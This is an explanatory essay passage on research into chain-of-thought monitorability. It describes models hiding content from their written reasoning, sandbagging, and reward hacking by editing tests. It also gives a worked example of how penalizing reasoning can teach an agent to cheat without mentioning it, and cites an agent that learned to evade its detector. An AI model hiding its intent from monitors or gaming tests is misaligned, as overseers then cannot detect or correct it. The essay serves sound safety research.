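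Models also have some control over what their written reasoning shows. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measured this with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. The 13 models tested followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling models they were being monitored raised compliance only slightly.

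AISI's December 2026 results are less reassuring because recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. Both tests gave the models explicit instructions, so they measure whether a model could keep something out of its reasoning but provide little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted.

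OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models became better at solving problems without written reasoning when their base model was better at predicting text, and after some architecture changes. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that together they suggest that models become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

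The finding about reinforcement learning complicates two earlier results. In the December 2025 evaluations, monitorability changed little over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, apart from an early increase. In the study of control over reasoning, one open model became more than ten times worse at following the study's instructions as it was trained on mathematics. These results can all be true, since they come from different models and partly measure different things. But a developer can't assume that reinforcement learning will keep a model's reasoning easy to read just because it did in an earlier model.

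Guan and colleagues found that noise explained an apparent drop in the December 2025 evaluations, where reasoning about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, had seemed to become less visible late in training. The researchers had used 30 runs with an incentive to underperform and 30 without to estimate how often each problem led to sandbagging, and had kept every problem that showed any increase. Even if the incentive had no effect, about half of the problems could show an increase by chance, and the monitor would then lose points for failing to detect sandbagging that never happened. The new method uses 60% of the runs to choose the problems and the other 40% to calculate the score. Under this method, too few problems remained after about step 600 to report a score.

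Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's results, that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using another frontier model to read an agent's actions and reasoning as typical practice, so the trend affects most developers. It also affects evidence gathered before release. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI relied on monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning for key evidence that the model was aligned, just as that reasoning was becoming less dependable.

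Developers could at least report such changes as they happen. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each with its own indicator. Because one failure can affect several indicators, it recommends looking for the earliest condition that no longer holds. Before spending money on a better monitor, a developer whose monitor misses something could then check whether the model had stopped writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported monitorability results in the documents it publishes with new models, and later added them for several older ones.

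### Why many researchers advise against training on the verdicts

Many researchers advise against lowering an agent's reward whenever a monitor detects misconduct in its reasoning, because training would then change the evidence that the monitor depends on.

Suppose an honest attempt to fix the invoicing program passes the tests 60% of the time, while editing the tests always works. The reward is 1 for passing, less a penalty of 1 if the agent's reasoning mentions editing the tests. An honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, openly planned cheating earns 0, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1. The penalty discourages open cheating, but if the agent ever cheats without mentioning it, training will favour that over honest work. The monitor's alerts would fall to zero whether the agent worked honestly or cheated without mentioning it, so the developer could easily mistake the cheating for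 success.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalizing models for "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught them to hide their intent.

Penalties for actions carry some of the same risk. The REALab agent, for example, learned to evade its detector. But the Qwen team's model had to act differently to avoid its penalty, while a model penalized for its reasoning may only need to change its wording. A developer who trains on actions and keeps the reasoning out of the reward can also use the reasoning as separate evidence of whether the penalty worked.

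Keeping the reasoning out of the reward doesn't protect it completely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes how rewarding only the final answer can still affect the reasoning, since much the same network produces both. A model that learns to make its answers look good may start to make its reasoning look good too. Monitoring could also favour models whose reasoning reveals less, over many training runs. If developers use a monitor to find and repair weaknesses in their training tasks, the weaknesses that remain will tend to be those that models exploited without saying so.

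The same paper also gives arguments for rewarding good reasoning, which might lead models to reason more safely and help developers supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. It calls for more research on whether those benefits are worth the loss of monitorability. Guan and colleagues report that OpenAI's stated aim is to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to the chain of thought, which leaves room for weak or indirect pressure.

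Developers can also apply that pressure by mistake. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during reinforcement learning. After investigating, it concluded that this was unlikely to have made the models much harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence fairly persuasive. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have caused.
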